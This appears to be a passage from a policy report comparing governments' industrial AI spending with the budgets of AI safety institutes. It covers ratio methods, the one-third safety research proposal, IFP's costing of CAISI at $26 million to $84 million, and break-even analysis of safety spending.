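
The ranges depend on what is counted and are not statistical margins of error. The British range leaves out the AI Hardware Plan and the wider security programmes, the European range assumes €150,000 per employee, and the American range covers fiscal 2026 only. Because the figures cover different things in each country, small differences between countries mean little. Canada and Singapore, for instance, have overlapping ranges, and this report does not break down either government's industrial funding in detail by grants, loans and shares.

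Converting the industrial totals to annual figures most reliably reduces their ratio to safety budgets, by a factor of 4 for Britain and about 11 for the US. Excluding private and unsecured money reduces it by a factor of 200 for the EU. Counting shares at less than face value reduces it moderately for Britain, and larger safety budgets reduce it everywhere.

Counting tax credits widens the gap between industrial and safety funding. So does counting only the AI Office's safety unit instead of the whole office, which multiplies the European ratio by 3.5. Valuing loans at fair value instead of their official cost also raises the industrial total, though hardly at all for the CHIPS programme. Annualising safety funding widens the gap when the safety total covers more years than the industrial total, as it may in Singapore.

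Converting both totals into another currency at the same exchange rate doesn't change the ratio between them. Neither does dividing both by the same number of years or applying the same private-investment multiplier to both. Adjusting for inflation does change the ratio, unless both sides spend their money on the same schedule. If a government gives an institute £60 million now and pays £440 million in industrial support three years later, then at 2% inflation the industrial money is worth about £415 million in today's prices, and the ratio falls from 7.3 to 6.9.

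## What a like-for-like ratio can and cannot show

Campaigners often use ratios of industrial support to safety funding to argue that a safety institute is underfunded. A ratio shows only how a government divides its money, so that claim needs separate evidence about what the institute has to do and what the work costs.

### Priorities and trends

Ministers can say that they take AI risks seriously while spending little on them, so how they divide a budget is some evidence of their priorities. The Center for AI Policy used its 2024 table in this way, arguing that American investment in AI safety did not match investment in AI advancement. It also noted that opponents of mandatory testing often call testing methods immature, and warned that an underfunded institute was unlikely to improve them.

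Ratios are more reliable for tracking one country over time than for comparing countries. If an analyst counts a fifth of chip subsidies as AI support when the true share is two-fifths, the industrial figure is half what it should be. The error is the same factor every year, so the trend is still right.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* tracks shares like these at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research. Research on robustness (how reliably AI systems behave in unfamiliar conditions) receives about 6% of the money each year. Interpretability (working out how a system reaches its answers) and fairness receive about 2% each. The share for privacy rose from 0.1% to about 5%, a clear change of priorities even if the NSF's definition of privacy research is debatable.

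However, the ratio can change because of either the industrial total or the safety institute's budget. For example, the expected growth of the chip tax credit could raise the American ratio in fiscal 2027 even if Congress gave CAISI a modest increase.

### Reserving a third of research money

Some proposals set a minimum ratio of safety spending to AI R&D spending. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023; published in *Science* in 2024), called on large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The money would fund research on problems such as overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors, testing for dangerous abilities and defending against misuse. The paper cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety.

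If safety receives a share s of a budget, the ratio of other spending to safety spending is (1 − s)/s. A one-third share gives a ratio of 2, and a one-eighth share gives a ratio of 7.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, puts federal spending on AI research and development at around $3.3 billion a year, a third of which is $1.1 billion. The NSF shares for robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy add up to about 15%, assuming no grant is counted twice. Even if all four areas count as safety, the NSF is at less than half the one-third target.

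In Britain, UKRI's AI commitment averages £400 million a year and the AI Security Institute's budget is £60 million, or 13% of the combined £460 million. The government could raise safety's share to a third by moving £93 million from other AI research, which would bring safety funding to £153 million. If it left the other research alone, it would need £140 million of new money, which would bring safety funding to £200 million. Both calculations assume that none of UKRI's £400 million already goes to safety research, though some of it probably does.

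The one-third proposal from Bengio and colleagues applies to research budgets. They did not propose spending a third of the $39 billion for American chip factories, or $13 billion, on safety.

A fixed share for safety grows automatically when a government spends more on AI research. But it depends on knowing the total, which SCSP found hard to track in the US, particularly for individual programmes. A department could also meet the target by relabelling research it already funds. If it has $300 million for AI research and calls $30 million of it safety, it can reach a third by giving the same label to $70 million of its existing work on reliability, without increasing any researcher's funding.

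How safety research works determines whether its budget should be a fixed share of industry spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing between research, safety and serving customers, and assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing devoted to safety rather than the absolute amount. That would be reasonable if each advance in AI created a proportionate amount of new safety work. The absolute amount matters more if the safety problems stay the same size however much the industry spends.

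Timing also matters in the model. Doing much of the safety work early, and serving customers less as a result, performs almost as well as the best rule tested. Requiring the same share of spending every year could therefore be a poor rule even if shares are the right unit.

### Buildings, chips and evaluators

The main objection to ratios is that industrial programmes and safety institutes buy things with very different prices. Suppose one country spends €1 billion a year on data centres and €20 million on an institute that can test every important new model. Another spends €20 million on a small industrial programme and €4 million on an institute that cannot fill its posts. The ratios of industrial to safety spending are 50 and 5, so the country with the better institute appears ten times worse.

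Industrial support is at least 100 times CAISI's budget, yet CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. CAISI and the British institute have also published a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. This is evidence that a small centre can do useful work, but weak evidence that CAISI has enough money, because a list of publications leaves out the models its staff had no time to test.

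The ratio also doesn't measure an institute's independence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff had begun answering informally to a White House office. By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Doubling its budget would halve the American ratio without changing whom its staff answer to.

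Defenders of ratios can reply that testing AI is more expensive than it sounds. A model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it. IFP argues that evaluators therefore have to try many arrangements to find out what the model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed because a test question was faulty. This work takes longer with more capable models, and the computing costs money.

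Few people can do this work, and AI companies want to hire them too. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes the government's difficulty in competing to pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell investments. It also reports shortages of computing for classified work. When industry grows and salaries rise, an institute needs more money to keep the same staff, which is a good reason to watch the ratio. But if the law caps what the institute can pay, a larger budget may not help it hire anyone, and permission to pay more could be more useful than another $10 million.

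The reply therefore supports some link between the two budgets, but not a fixed one. An institute's workload depends mostly on how many models companies release and how hard they are to test. If a government pays for twice as many data centres, its institute will not necessarily have twice as many models to test.

The two budgets may partly serve the same goal. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that a country gains only the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could therefore overtake an early adopter. On this view, some safety spending is also industrial policy, so it is misleading to use a ratio that treats it as the opposite of spending on data centres.

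### Costing the work directly

The alternative is to list an institute's tasks and price them. IFP did this in 2026 for two versions of CAISI. A limited centre, costing $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations, write baseline standards and give policymakers a clearer view of the main risks. A fully equipped one, costing $84 million a year, could carry out all its tasks, including helping to set up a network for banks and utilities to share reports of AI-enabled attacks.

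Most of the cost is staff. IFP estimated how many people each task would need and assumed each person would earn $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplied that salary by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives about $350,000 a person. It also added one support worker for every six to ten technical staff.

The remaining costs are percentages. IFP added 10% to the staff bill for other overheads, then added contracts and grants at 10% of the new subtotal and computing at 8%. If P is the staff bill, the total is

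P × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298 P

Working backwards from the two totals gives this approximate breakdown:

| Component | Limited centre | Fully equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $20.0m | $64.7m |
| Other overheads | $2.0m | $6.5m |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2m | $7.1m |
| Computing | $1.8m | $5.7m |
| Total | $26.0m | $84.0m |

At $350,000 each, the staff bills would pay for about 57 people in the limited centre and 185 in the full one.

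Working forwards gives a slightly lower answer. The full centre's tasks cost $52 million. If all of that is for staff, adding support workers and the percentages brings the total to between $74 million and $79 million. The remaining $5–10 million may come from leadership posts or from details in IFP's spreadsheet.

The computing figure looks like the weakest part of the estimate. IFP sets it as a percentage of the other costs, but the real cost depends on how many tests the centre runs and on which models. Tripling the computing figure would raise the total to about $95 million. IFP also acknowledges that its flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. If the average cost per person were 20% higher, the full centre would need about $101 million.

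These uncertainties are large but easier to settle than an argument about ratios. Someone who thinks 185 people is too many can name the tasks that CAISI should drop. The president's request of $27 million for fiscal 2027 is almost exactly what the limited centre would cost, so Congress can see what the money would buy. The Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that the White House prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which are much more capable of cyberattacks. IFP's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* repeats the call for at least $84 million a year and also recommends letting the centre advise senior officials and AI companies directly.

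Research programmes need to be costed separately. New Lines Institute (2026), another think tank, proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on "neuro-symbolic" AI for uses where failures are dangerous. This kind of AI combines machine learning with explicit logical rules. The proposal comes to $300 million a year, over three times the cost of a fully equipped CAISI, but it would pay for developing a technology rather than testing other people's.

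### Would matching Britain cost $850 million?

IFP supports its estimate with its own ratio. It writes that the US would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it matched the share of total government budget that the UK spends on its own. IFP does not show the calculation.

British public spending was roughly £1.35 trillion in 2025–26, and the AI Security Institute's £66 million was about 0.005% of it. The same fraction of US federal spending, about $7 trillion, is only $340 million. Other denominators give different answers:

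| What the institute's £66m is divided by | What the fraction is applied to | Implied US budget |
|---|---|---|
| All UK public spending, £1.35tn | US federal spending, $7tn | $340m |
| All UK public spending, £1.35tn | US federal, state and local spending, $11tn | $540m |
| UK GDP, £3tn | US GDP, $30tn | $660m |
| Day-to-day spending by UK departments, £0.52tn | US federal spending, $7tn | $890m |

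The last row comes closest to IFP's figure. Recalculated with the institute's later budget of £60 million, it gives $810 million, so the two results fall on either side of that figure. IFP may therefore have divided by the day-to-day budgets of British departments, which leave out state pensions, most benefits, debt interest and investment. The American total includes all of these, so the fractions would not be comparable. This is an inference from rounded figures, and IFP may have calculated its figure another way.

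The second row is arguably the fairest version of IFP's comparison, because the British total includes spending by local councils. Even $340 million is four times the cost of the fully equipped centre, so IFP is right that its proposal is modest by British standards.

Matching Britain's share is a poor way to set an American budget, because testing a model costs about the same in Washington as in London, however much the US government spends on other things, such as pensions. The $84 million estimate is better evidence of what CAISI needs than either $340 million or $850 million.

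### Working backwards from possible harm

Costing the tasks shows how much money the work would take, but not whether it is worth buying. Break-even analysis estimates how much good a programme would have to do to cover its cost. In March 2026 RAND applied this method to a major national research programme on making AI trustworthy. According to Society Speaks' summary, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), RAND examined whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

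In its simplest form, the method needs three numbers. If a programme costs C, brings other benefits worth B and reduces the probability of a disaster that would cost L, it breaks even when the reduction in probability is

Δp = (C − B) / L

A $10 billion programme whose only benefit is making a $1 trillion disaster less likely breaks even if it lowers the probability by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the programme would have to lower the probability by ten points, which is much harder to believe. With other benefits, a smaller reduction is enough. If more trustworthy AI brought $4 billion of extra business, the reduction needed in the trillion-dollar case would fall to 0.6 points.

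The same method works for frequent, smaller accidents. Jackson expects these to become normal and cites scenarios that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. If AI accidents cost the US $50 billion a year, a programme costing $1 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing 2% of the damage.

The cost of a disaster is hard to estimate when nothing like it has happened. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

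Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to human extinction (described in Gilson, 2026). In *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk*, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations count for nothing. If the danger falls within the next two decades, 5% a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For example, if people would give up a year's income to remove the risk, spreading that amount over twenty years would come to 5% of income a year.

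Jones's figure of one per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion, roughly 3,600 times the cost of a fully equipped CAISI. It covers everything the country might do about the risk. No single testing centre could usefully spend more than a tiny part of it, even if safety as a whole is worth that much.

The effect of the spending is the least certain number in these calculations. The US government invests nearly $150 billion a year in research and development, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) notes that estimates of the return vary wildly with the method and data. Safety research is even harder to judge because its main benefit is that certain disasters do not happen. Whether to fund a $10 billion programme to prevent a $1 trillion disaster could depend on whether the research lowers the disaster's probability by half a percentage point or by two, and no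 existing data can show which is right.
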